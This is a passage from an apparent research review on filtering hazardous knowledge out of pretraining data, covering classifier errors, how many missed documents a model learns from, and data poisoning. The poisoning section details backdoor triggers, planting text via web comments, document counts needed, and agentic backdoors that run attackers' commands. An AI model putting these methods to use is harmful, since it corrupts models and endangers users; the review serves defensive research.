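To see what happens when the classifier is worse, Rathi and Radford flipped a random share of its labels, from medical to non-medical and the reverse, then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the result. The classifier already disagreed with 11% of the labels from the sparse autoencoder. If a share r of its labels is flipped, the total error rate becomes

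0.11 × (1 − r) + 0.89 × r = 0.11 + 0.78r

Flipping 5% of labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Even small increases like this made filtering much less effective. Further errors did less damage because the filter had already lost most of its effect.

Counting tokens makes this sensitivity easier to understand. The 521-million-parameter model trained on about 10 billion tokens. If a tenth of those were medical and the classifier had caught them all, flipping 5% of its labels would let through about 50 million medical tokens. The next section covers how much a model can learn from text that gets through.

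Random flips imitate real labeling mistakes imperfectly. A real classifier tends to miss borderline text, while random flips let through the most informative medical terms as often as marginal ones, so in that respect the experiment may overstate the harm from labeling errors. But real errors can also cluster in one topic that the classifier never learned to recognize. A model could then learn that topic almost unhindered, even if the overall error rate is low.

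### Lowering the threshold

A developer with a mediocre classifier can set it to flag text more readily. The filter then removes nearly all the medical text and a good deal of harmless text, but enough harmless text may remain for a large model to learn the other subjects. Rathi and Radford wanted high loss on medical text and low loss elsewhere, and they found that stricter thresholds moved their models toward this combination as the models grew. At any given size, however, a stricter threshold also made the model worse at everything else.

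They conclude that even a bad classifier can become an effective filter with enough training compute. Their evidence is indirect, because they varied the threshold of their best classifier. In a separate experiment, they set classifiers of different quality to flag exactly 20% of tokens each, and the better classifiers still made better filters. A lower threshold can reduce the harm from a poor classifier, but a developer who can get a better one should still prefer it.

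Glarou and Jaggi used this remedy on a weaker document classifier, with an F1 of only 0.78. At the threshold that maximized F1, it would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus. They lowered the threshold until the filter caught 99% of them, at a precision of 45%. The filter then removed 20% of all tokens. The resulting models were no worse at predicting the kind of web text that remained, but their loss on biology questions increased. For a rarer hazard, even an imprecise filter would discard much less of the corpus, though most of what it discarded would still come from neighboring sciences.

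Delaying the filter is a worse way to save labels. When Rathi and Radford trained on unfiltered text for the first 40% of training before they began masking, the filter was about a tenth as effective as when they applied it from the start. A developer therefore can't label just the last part of the corpus and expect most of the benefit.

### Coarse labels and weak labels

Autoencoder features may not exist for a specialized weapons topic, so a developer may have only document labels. Rathi and Radford tested this case by having Claude Sonnet 4 label whole documents or sentences. Each token took the label of its document or sentence, so "the" in a medical paper counted as medical. Token classifiers trained on these crude labels were only slightly worse than one trained on the autoencoder's labels. Models trained on text filtered with the crude labels also lost nearly as much medical knowledge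 as those trained on text filtered with the autoencoder's labels, although the gap grew somewhat with model size.

This probably works because many of the errors cancel out. "The" appears in both medical and non-medical documents, so the classifier learns that it is uninformative, while "catheter" appears mostly in medical ones.

In another experiment, Rathi and Radford trained a weak classifier, based on language models of 13 million parameters, on up to half of their labeled data. They used it to label the other half, then trained a stronger classifier, based on 224-million-parameter models, on those labels. The stronger classifier was more accurate than the weak one at classifying tokens, but consistently less accurate at classifying documents.

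Rathi and Radford don't explain the difference, but the number of examples may be part of it. Their larger probe has about 1,800 weights, and half of the training data contains around four million tokens, enough for many of the teacher's errors to average out. The same half contains only 64,000 documents. If the number of examples does matter, a document classifier might show the same improvement with many more documents.

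The weak labeler's errors also have to be varied enough to average out. If it always labels papers on one technique as harmless because it doesn't recognize the technique's name, the stronger classifier trained on its labels will probably learn to do the same.

### How many labels this requires

The 8.2 million labeled tokens are about one in 4,400 of the tokens the largest model trained on, but the classifier still had to label the whole corpus.

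Models produced almost all of those labels. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the labels came from Gemma's features and Claude. For their document classifier, Glarou and Jaggi used Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, to label 50,000 web pages. They labeled only 300 by hand to check the model, which had an F1 of 0.89 against those 300.

Coarse labels make it more realistic to use experts for a dangerous subject, because an expert can judge a whole document much faster than they can judge each word in it. At the earlier estimate of $4 per label, having experts label as many documents as Rathi and Radford used would cost about $510,000. Fewer might be enough, but nobody has tested how few expert labels a hazard classifier needs.

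Relying on machine labels is riskier for a leading developer than it was in these experiments. The labelers were far more capable than the models in training, and both teams chose a subject that the labelers knew well. Rathi and Radford point out that labelers so much more capable than the model being trained are harder to find as models grow. Training a strong classifier on weak labels could help, but they demonstrated this only with very small models.

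Rathi and Radford's F1 scores don't show that documents are easier to classify than tokens, because they scored the two classifiers against different labels. They measured the document classifier's F1 of 0.941 against Claude's labels, and the token classifier's 0.894 against the autoencoder's labels, which they describe as systematically noisy. A token classifier that correctly ignored this noise would score below 1, and one that copied it would score too high.

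### Labeling by influence

Rathi and Radford's classifier identifies tokens about medicine, but the tokens that matter are those that improve a model's medical ability. A passage on general laboratory technique, for example, could improve a dangerous ability without mentioning anything hazardous. Rathi and Radford suggest choosing tokens by their measured influence on the model.

*Bergson* (2026), which describes software for tracing a model's abilities back to its training data, reports an early test of removing individual tokens. The researchers took O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly from WMDP's hazardous papers. They estimated how much each token had contributed to performance on WMDP's biology questions, then repeated the fine-tuning without the most influential 10% of tokens. Loss on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with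 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

Random removal is a weak comparison because a good topic classifier would also beat it. The method also needs a model that has already learned some of the hazardous material, and a benchmark for measuring influence. It may be more useful for finding what a topic classifier misses than for labeling trillions of tokens.

### Does the trend continue in larger models?

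Rathi and Radford worry that filtering could become less effective again once models pass some size. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that slip through, or from a handful of documents it finds with a search tool. They think filtering would still help, because the model would have to reason at length about the subject, which would give monitoring systems more text to inspect.

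Later work extends the trend but doesn't resolve this worry. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters without collections of text on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered ones as size increased. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which they can do from other text. Larger models gain more from the specialized text itself, so removing it hurts their performance more.

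They removed whole collections rather than labeling individual tokens, and ran only one experiment at each of the two largest sizes. Their remaining data included ordinary educational web pages, which presumably contained some material on the removed subjects, but that material did not reverse the trend by 5 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues' protein filter also became more effective as models grew to 3 billion parameters, but its labels were almost perfect, so it provides little evidence about what larger models learn from examples a filter misses.

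## How much missed text does a model need to learn from?

Recall is the share of hazardous text that a filter catches, but what a model learns depends on the amount that gets through. When Shilov and colleagues filtered Spanish out of their bilingual stories, the model became better at Spanish if the filter missed even a small share of it. One percent of the Spanish text in that corpus was about 7 million tokens, while 1% of the text on a rare weapons technique might be a handful of documents. A more useful measure is therefore the number of exposures, meaning how many times a model encounters a particular fact during training.

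### How often a fact has to appear

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of general-knowledge questions. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with ten such documents and more than 55% of those with ten thousand. The researchers read a sample of the documents and found that only a third contained enough information to answer the question, so of ten documents, only about three may state the fact.

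People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed it on questions that had few. A model of that size had apparently learned little from only a few documents.

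In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about invented people and places into the training data of the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, an open model. Each time the model trained on a passage, the probability it gave to the right answer jumped, then fell as training continued on other text. Every tenfold increase in later training erased roughly another fifth of the gain.

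On this account, a model learns a fact only if the next mention comes before the effect of the last one has faded. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap that still allows learning the learnability threshold. They estimate it at about 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens for the larger model, and mostly 13 to 135 billion for the smaller one. These are long extrapolations, since the researchers followed the models for only about 6 billion tokens after the last insertion. The threshold shrinks considerably if the model trains on smaller batches.

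Models also learn less from rare facts when the training data contains a lot of unrelated text. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter with 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit with 100 exposures. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, the amount stored fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but by a factor of only 1.3 at 1,000 exposures. Missed hazardous text would make up far less than one eighth of a web corpus.

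None of this establishes a minimum number of exposures. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) argues that there may be no clear moment at which a model has learned a fact, and treats accuracy as a curve that varies with how often the model encounters the fact. *LMEnt* (2025) found that models learned some facts mentioned only one to ten times and forgot others mentioned more than a thousand times.

### Ten copies or five hundred

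Suppose that 500 documents in a corpus of a trillion tokens state a hazardous fact, and that the filter has 98% recall. If each document has an independent 2% chance of getting through, an average of 10 will remain, usually between 4 and 16. The chance that the filter removes all 500 is about 1 in 24,000. The filter is much more likely to remove a fact completely if few documents state it. A fact stated in only five documents has a 90% chance of disappearing.

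Ten evenly spaced copies would be 100 billion tokens apart, while the original 500 would be 2 billion apart. By Chang and colleagues' estimates, a 1-billion-parameter model would forget most facts over the longer gap, but a 7-billion-parameter model might still retain some of them. Kandpal and colleagues' results also suggest that removing 98% of the copies would have a modest effect. If accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of documents, going from 500 documents to 10 would lower BLOOM's accuracy from about 42% to 25%, a loss of less than half of its correct answers.

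A classifier tends to treat similar documents alike, so in practice its misses aren't independent. For example, two filters could both have 98% recall on a set of hazardous facts that each appear in 500 documents. The first might miss 2% of the documents about every fact, leaving about 10 for each. The second might catch every document about 49 out of 50 facts and miss all 500 about the fiftieth. A model trained on the text left by the second filter would learn that last fact as well as if there had been no filter.

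The second filter might still be safer if the facts it missed were scattered across biology and mostly unrelated. But a classifier probably misses text that shares a technique it wasn't trained on, a community's slang or a document type, so the missed facts are likely to be related, perhaps as steps of one dangerous procedure. Developers should therefore measure recall separately for each technique, format and language, and focus on the worst result.

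How much a model learns from missed documents also depends on how similar their wording is. If the wording is identical, routine deduplication may remove most of them, and the model may learn less from the remaining copies than from varied documents. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, models forgot repeated passages faster than paraphrased ones, though both ended up at about the same level. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), which describes models trained to name the web page that answers a query, reports a clearer difference. Repeating the same queries in training didn't help with new ones, but training on 16 different queries per page raised accuracy on new ones from 18.6% to 30.6%. Missing hundreds of differently worded forum posts may therefore be worse than missing hundreds of copies of a single page.

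Language is a special case. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, inserted 2,048 invented facts into the training data of bilingual models, in one or both languages. They estimated that in small models, an exposure in one language helped the model answer in the other 0.9% as much as a same-language exposure for English and Arabic, and 1.9% as much for English and Russian. At 7 billion parameters, the highest figure was only 5.9%.

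At the rate for Russian, 500 missed Russian pages would help a small model answer in English about as much as 10 English pages would. But anyone who asked in Russian would benefit from all 500. O'Brien and colleagues trained their biology filter only on English, and a developer who also tested the model only in English could easily overlook the difference between the two languages.

### Learning a subject from fragments

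A model can also learn a subject from text that no one would label as being about it, as GPT-2 did with French. OpenAI had removed non-English pages from its training data, but about 10 megabytes of French remained in the 40-gigabyte corpus. Much of it was phrases quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford cite a writer who says he is not the cleverest man in the world, then adds in French that he is not an imbecile. GPT-2 learned from such fragments to translate French into English crudely, and English into French less well.

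French is well suited to this kind of learning because almost any French sentence repeats the same common words and grammar, and the surrounding English often explains what the phrase means. But unrelated fragments of biology don't repeat the temperature at which a particular laboratory step works. Scattered passages that the labeling misses are therefore more likely to give a model general familiarity with a subject than specific details.

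Influence studies trace a model's output back to the training text that made it more likely. Roger Grosse and colleagues did this in 2023 with models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that influence varied widely between tokens in the same document. In the larger models, the most influential passages tended to share the output's ideas, not just its wording. A classifier that recognizes hazardous vocabulary would miss some of these passages. Influence calculations are approximate, though, and a passage that affects one answer may contribute little to a broader ability.

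Models can also infer facts that no training document states. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on the distances between known cities and an unnamed one. The models could then identify the unnamed city as Paris, although the fine-tuning data never named it. This is worrying for filtering, since a developer could remove every explicit statement of a fact and still leave enough evidence to reconstruct it. But the fine-tuning data contained many examples that all pointed to the same hidden fact, and even then the models often failed on harder problems.

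Evidence from pretraining is more limited. Chang and colleagues tested whether OLMo could complete statements that combined several sentences from a passage inserted into its training data. Training on the passage raised the probability of the correct completion less than it did for facts stated outright, but the gain faded more slowly. All the pieces came from a single passage, so the task is much easier than assembling a fact from separate documents.

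### Facts and tasks

A model that has learned some hazardous facts may still be unable to guide someone through a procedure. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all ten steps of a procedure right 35% of the time. At 60% per step, that falls to 0.6%. Removing some of the hazardous training text can therefore reduce performance on a long task much more than scores on individual questions. This protection is weakest when the missed text is mostly about one technique, because the model may then learn every step.

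A model with partial knowledge often gives answers that are wrong in ways a novice would not notice. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. The largest version of Meta's Llama, with 405 billion parameters, gave fully correct references 72% of the time, while the 8-billion-parameter version did so 30% of the time. Models often named a real paper but got the year, authors or journal wrong. Similar errors in a laboratory protocol could defeat an attacker who can't check them, but an expert or a system that can search the literature might correct them.

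Skills seem to require more examples than facts. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) inserted two artificial tasks into the training data of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. In one task, models had to compare arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order. The researchers tested them on pairs they had never seen, so they had to learn the rule. Larger models learned much rarer tasks than smaller ones. But even at the lowest frequency, one example in every ten batches, a full training run contained about 5,000 examples.

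That is far more than the ten copies in the earlier example, but the comparison may be too reassuring. A model has to learn a task made of random tokens from scratch, whereas a real laboratory procedure uses skills the model has already learned from harmless text, so a few descriptions of the unfamiliar part could be enough.

### Do misses matter more in larger models?

Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models will need more accurate classifiers because they learn more from each example. They also cite evidence, discussed in the next section, that the number of planted documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. Rathi and Radford's measurements seem to conflict with this argument, since their filters became more effective with every increase in model size.

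There is good evidence that larger models learn rarer things. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, each exposure had a bigger effect on the 7-billion-parameter model than on the smaller one. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) used Wikipedia page views to estimate how popular a fact must be before a model reliably knows it, and found that this threshold generally falls as a power law with model size. Huang and colleagues suggest that in a small model, updates from common text overwrite what it has just learned from a rare example, while a larger model has room to keep it until the next such example arrives.

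The size of the advantage is very uncertain. Smith and colleagues fitted a formula in which a reference score from 0 to 1 depends on the number of parameters P and the number of papers on the topic S:

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is in billions, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the formula applied to filtering, a model only 3.4 times as large would make up for a filter that removed 98% of the papers. *Octen-WebGR* implies that model size helps far less. In its experiments, a model with 14 billion parameters and two exposures per query did slightly worse on the trained queries than one with 0.6 billion parameters and 16 exposures. At that rate, a model would have to be several hundred times as large to make up for a 98% cut.

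Smith and colleagues' figure probably exaggerates the effect of size. They had no access to the models' training data, and the number of papers on a topic is a poor guide to how often any one paper appears in that data. Larger models may also have had better training. Even the largest model they tested, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored only 0.43 on a topic with 32 papers. Kandpal and colleagues had earlier estimated that a model like BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions about rare facts.

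Both sides of the dispute can still be right, because they measure different things. Rathi and Radford's compute slowdown compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one, and it can grow even while the filtered model learns more. Suppose a developer uses 100 times as much compute and the slowdown rises from 30 to 300. The filter now looks ten times as effective, but the filtered model also has more hazardous knowledge. It used to match an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the original compute, and now it matches one trained with a third. Rathi and Radford's filtered models did keep getting better at predicting medical text as they grew, only more slowly than the unfiltered ones.

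The gap between the two models could also widen at first and narrow later. The table applies Smith and colleagues' formula to a topic on which an unfiltered model initially scores 10%, assuming the filter removes 98% of the relevant text.

| Model size | Unfiltered score | Filtered score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting size | 10.0% | 4.8% | 5.2 |
| 10 times as large | 32.8% | 18.3% | 14.5 |
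| 100 times as large | 68.2% | 49.5% | 18.7 |
| 1,000 times as large | 90.4% | 81.2% | 9.2 |

The exact sizes mean little, given the doubts about the formula, but a similar pattern would appear with any score that has a floor and a ceiling. The unfiltered model improves first because it has more text to learn from. Once its score nears the ceiling, the filtered model catches up. Someone who tested only the first three sizes would conclude that filtering becomes more effective at each larger size, even though the filtered model's score had risen tenfold.

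Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues' had 5 billion, so their experiments may cover only the part of this curve where the gap widens. They also can't establish that the gap will eventually narrow. If a fact's remaining copies are so far apart that even a very large model forgets each one before the next, the filtered model may never catch up.

### An experiment that could settle it

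Testing this would require training models of very different sizes while controlling exactly how much hazardous text remains. Rathi and Radford varied the number of misses by flipping labels, but only in models of up to 521 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues measured how loss on Spanish changed as they added Spanish text, but their largest model in that test had 64 million parameters.

A better method might build on the invented facts that Chang, Gaber and their colleagues used. Researchers could invent a harmless technical subject that no other text in the corpus mentions, with a few dozen facts and a task that requires combining them. They could train models of perhaps 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters with 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 documents about each fact. In some runs, the documents would cover all the facts evenly, as they would if documents were missed independently. In others, the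 same number of documents would cover one part of the subject completely.

The main result would be the number of documents a model of each size needs to reach a fixed score, on the facts and on the task. If larger models need fewer documents, their filters will need higher recall, and the rate of decline would indicate how much higher. If the number stays constant, developers could use a fixed limit on missed documents. Models trained on none of the documents would serve as a control. If their scores also rose with size, they would be inferring the subject from neighboring fields, which a more accurate classifier would not prevent.

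Researchers could save compute by adding the documents to the training data of a partly trained model, as Chang and colleagues did. Their 2,500 training steps took about three days on eight GPUs. But that covers only about 10 billion tokens, too few to test copies spaced 100 billion tokens apart, so at least some of the models would need much longer training. An invented subject also can't reproduce the pattern of what a real classifier misses. To estimate that pattern, a developer would have to collect documents its own filter had missed and repeat the experiment with the same mix of languages, formats and topics.

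## Can someone plant dangerous data that the labels miss?

Data poisoning is the placing of text in a training corpus to change what a model learns. An attacker can choose the subject, the wording and the number of copies, so a filter may catch a smaller share of planted text than of ordinary hazardous web text.

An attacker could have any of four aims:

- slipping hazardous knowledge past the filter, so that the model learns it
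- corrupting the examples that train the classifier, so that it labels other text wrongly
- provoking false alarms, so that the developer deletes useful text
- planting a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model behave as the attacker wants when a particular trigger appears

Most of the experiments concern backdoors, which hazard classifiers aren't designed to detect. A document that teaches a model to write gibberish after a certain phrase doesn't have to mention weapons, so even a perfect biology filter would leave it in the corpus.

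### Getting text into a corpus

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether this was realistic. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, and some were on expired domains that anyone could buy. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets. They also estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles into a published snapshot before editors reverted them. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. The researchers made no edits, and they expected bans and rate limits to keep a real attacker well below these figures. At the time, they knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size.

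Wikipedia is a tiny part of a modern corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) looked at the rest of the web, where many pages accept public comments. They inserted text into saved copies of web pages and ran them through the tools that prepare an open training corpus. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 72% of the inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying these gives a 0.13% chance that text aimed at a random page would reach the corpus. To plant 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages.

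Those filters don't check for hazardous subjects. If a hazard filter with 98% recall caught planted text as well as ordinary hazardous text, an attacker would have to plant fifty times as many pages, about 9.5 million. But Graf and colleagues assume that attackers can run any published filter themselves, so a developer shouldn't count on 98%. This is a reason to keep the exact classifier and threshold private, although outsiders then can't check how well the filter works.

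### Planted misinformation and planted knowledge

The closest experiment to planting hazardous knowledge comes from medicine. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular training corpus, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors but did as well as uncorrupted models on standard benchmarks. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8%.

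Hazardous knowledge could be easier or harder to plant than misinformation. It could be easier because other text in the corpus would rarely contradict a true but obscure fact about a weapon, whereas many correct statements contradict a false medical claim. It could be harder because a usable weapons procedure consists of many facts that have to fit together, whereas a model can repeat a false claim after learning a single association. The benchmark result is worrying in either case, because a developer who tests only with WMDP could miss planted knowledge on a topic its questions don't cover.

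It is also unclear who would plant such data. Anyone who can write hundreds of accurate documents about a weapons technique already knows the technique. They could put it in a prompt or, by the earlier estimates, fine-tune an open-weight model on it for a few hundred dollars at most. Planting makes more sense for someone who wants strangers to get the information from a company's closed model, or who wants to embarrass the company. Even then, the attacker would have to post the information publicly, where those strangers could read it without a model.

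### Hidden triggers

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested whether planted behavior survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. In separate experiments, they tried to make the models write gibberish, reveal private prompts, comply with harmful requests, or favor certain products and false facts. Every attack except the one on harmful requests still had a measurable effect after the later training. The gibberish attack worked even when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

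Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs a roughly constant number of poisoned documents, rather than a fixed share of the corpus, so a larger corpus is not necessarily harder to poison. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, mostly on 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

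The researchers measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and is higher for less predictable text. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 420,000 of the 260 billion tokens in the largest model's training data, or 0.00016%. Their share of the smallest model's data was about 20 times as large, but the attack worked about equally well on both models.

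Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic chatbot training.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behavior, in which an AI agent runs an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to train the models as agents. In one test, they planted about 500,000 documents, 0.1% of the corpus, and gave their 4-billion-parameter model 32 tries at each prompt. The model ran the command at least once on 93% of prompts with one kind of trigger and on 10.5% with another. They tried smaller amounts only with the less effective trigger, and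 in a single run with 2,500 documents, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents were short, but together they contained slightly more text than the 250 that were enough to produce gibberish. The amount of planted text needed therefore seems to depend heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do.

Filtering can still limit the harm from a backdoor it doesn't catch. A trigger that switches off a model's refusals can expose only what the model has learned, so it is of little use for weapons work if the filter has kept that knowledge out of the model.

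### Do larger models need ever more accurate classifiers?

Shilov and colleagues' inference that larger models need more accurate classifiers rests partly on this constant count. Suppose that N documents are enough to teach a model something, whatever its size, and that the unfiltered corpus contains H such documents. The filter has to miss fewer than N of them, so

recall > 1 − N ÷ H

Developers train larger models on larger corpora, so H grows while N stays the same. By the earlier estimate, O'Brien and colleagues' main corpus contained about 4.1 million hazardous documents. If N were 250, their filter would have needed more than 99.994% recall, and a filter for a corpus ten times as large would need more than 99.9994%.

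But N must be far larger than 250 for biology as a whole. At 98% recall, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist would have missed about 80,000 hazardous documents, yet the model trained on the remaining data scored no better than chance when it rated each answer separately.

A gibberish trigger is much easier to learn than biology. Every poisoned document demonstrates the same rule over hundreds of random tokens. The model only has to spread its probability widely once the trigger appears, without memorizing any of those tokens. The 80,000 missed documents, by contrast, would cover many separate facts, some mentioned only a few times.

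The inference is more convincing for a single claim repeated many times. Graf and colleagues also planted text that favored one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how much more often the models preferred the favored company. They report the planted text as a share of the corpus, but each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so we can estimate the amounts.

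| Parameters | Planted share | Planted tokens | Shift before chat training (points) | Shift after chat training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

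Before chat training, the shift depended much more on the amount of planted text than on its share of the corpus. The larger model shifted about as much with 520,000 planted tokens as the smaller model did with 260,000, although the larger model's corpus was 20 times as large. This agrees with what Souly and colleagues found for a trigger, but here the planted text shifted a preference.

After chat training on clean data, most of the effect disappeared in the larger model. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for their backdoor, which was strongest in their largest model after all later training. They suggest that clean training can teach an agent to use its tools without correcting a false belief it picked up in pretraining. Hazardous facts might also last, since ordinary chat data would seldom mention them.

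General damage to a model depends instead on the share of the training data that is corrupted. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly C × ε^a, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. A fixed number of corrupted documents makes up a smaller share of a larger corpus.

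The constant count is therefore a good reason to worry about one planted fact or rule, but only weak evidence about how accurate labels must be to keep out a broad technical skill. Hu and colleagues say it is still unknown whether an attacker could plant behavior that is more than a memorized string. The experiment proposed in the previous section, which uses an invented technical subject, would help answer this.

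### Attacks on the labeling process

The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes label flipping, in which an attacker changes training labels to make a model less accurate. An outsider can rarely change a developer's labels, but may be able to write some of the text that the developer labels. For example, about 60,000 of the 198,184 examples that trained O'Brien and colleagues' classifier were web pages.

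A large training set may not dilute the effect of a few poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter chat model and found that the number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Hazard classifiers are often fine-tuned language models too, so they might behave similarly, although the researchers didn't test any.

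Checking a classifier's training set is much cheaper than checking a corpus. If experts read 6,000 random examples from a set as large as the one O'Brien and colleagues used and find none corrupted, the rule of three puts the number of corrupted examples in the whole set at no more than about 100. At $4 per label, the check would cost $24,000. The developer can also take more of the examples from sources of known origin, such as published papers, but would still need some web pages so that the classifier works on ordinary text.

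An attacker who provokes false alarms looks less dangerous. If a filter discards whole pages, the attacker could remove a useful article by posting a single alarming comment under it. But few pages have comments, and false alarms did little harm to O'Brien and colleagues' models. An attacker could do more damage to a small field or a language with few pages. Developers can reduce this risk by labeling comments separately from articles, or by removing only the flagged passage.

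### Defenses

To guard against planted data, developers can use provenance, the record of where text came from and when it appeared. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages that accept comments without a login, and comparing copies of a page from different crawls to find text that someone added later. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint, for every item in a dataset so that anyone who downloads it can detect changes. The maintainers of several datasets they studied adopted this. But strict checks also reject images that have been changed harmlessly, such as by resizing. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes.

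Trusted sources help only if they catch malicious edits before the developer copies the text. Carlini and colleagues estimate that holding back a Wikipedia snapshot for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of reverted vandalism from 50% to 90%. They add that only trusted moderators should be able to make changes during the delay, because attackers could otherwise delete good text. Developers could also accept a claim only if it appears on many independent websites, but this would work poorly for science, where a correct result may appear in a single paper.

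Deduplication makes it harder to plant many copies of one document, but in Graf and colleagues' simulation, removing duplicate pages didn't reduce the amount of planted text that survived. Comparing passages instead of whole pages might work better, because the same comment can appear under many different articles. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two thirds of the planted claims. Hazardous facts would probably survive about as well as claims, since a good rewrite preserves meaning.

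A second classifier can check the data that the first one passed, but general-purpose detectors do badly when planted text looks ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 planted examples with 5,040 ordinary ones from a mathematics dataset. Most of the detectors found none of the planted examples, and the best had an F1 of 0.378. An auditor looking for weapons-related biology has an easier task because the subject itself helps identify the planted text.

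Some detectors look for patterns across many documents instead of judging each one alone. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes one for captioned images that suppressed a range of attacks without being given the share of data that was poisoned. The detector also flagged some examples in clean datasets, and attackers who adapt to it remain a problem. Comparing documents is well suited to detecting poisoning, because an attacker who needs hundreds of documents to teach a model one thing has to give them something in common.

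Developers can also test their own defenses. Zhang and colleagues propose planting harmless backdoors in large training runs to find out when models learn them and whether they last. A developer could add invented, harmless documents to the raw data, train the filter to treat their subject as hazardous, and count how many reach the final corpus. This would measure the whole pipeline's recall, but only for the kinds of planted text the developer thought of.

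None of these checks can guarantee a clean corpus. Gradient routing, the subject of the next section, may limit what a model learns from unlabeled hazardous text. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to monitor a deployed agent's actions, since the agent has to run a command before it can cause harm. Alber and colleagues built a similar monitor for medical answers. It checks them against a database of established medical relationships and caught 91.9% of the harmful ones. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without such monitors.

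Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to commit to the planted text first, while the developer can inspect the data later with knowledge of newer attacks. To use this advantage, a developer has to rescan its stored corpus, including documents that earlier filters passed, with an updated classifier before each new training run.

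## Can labels on only part of the data be enough?

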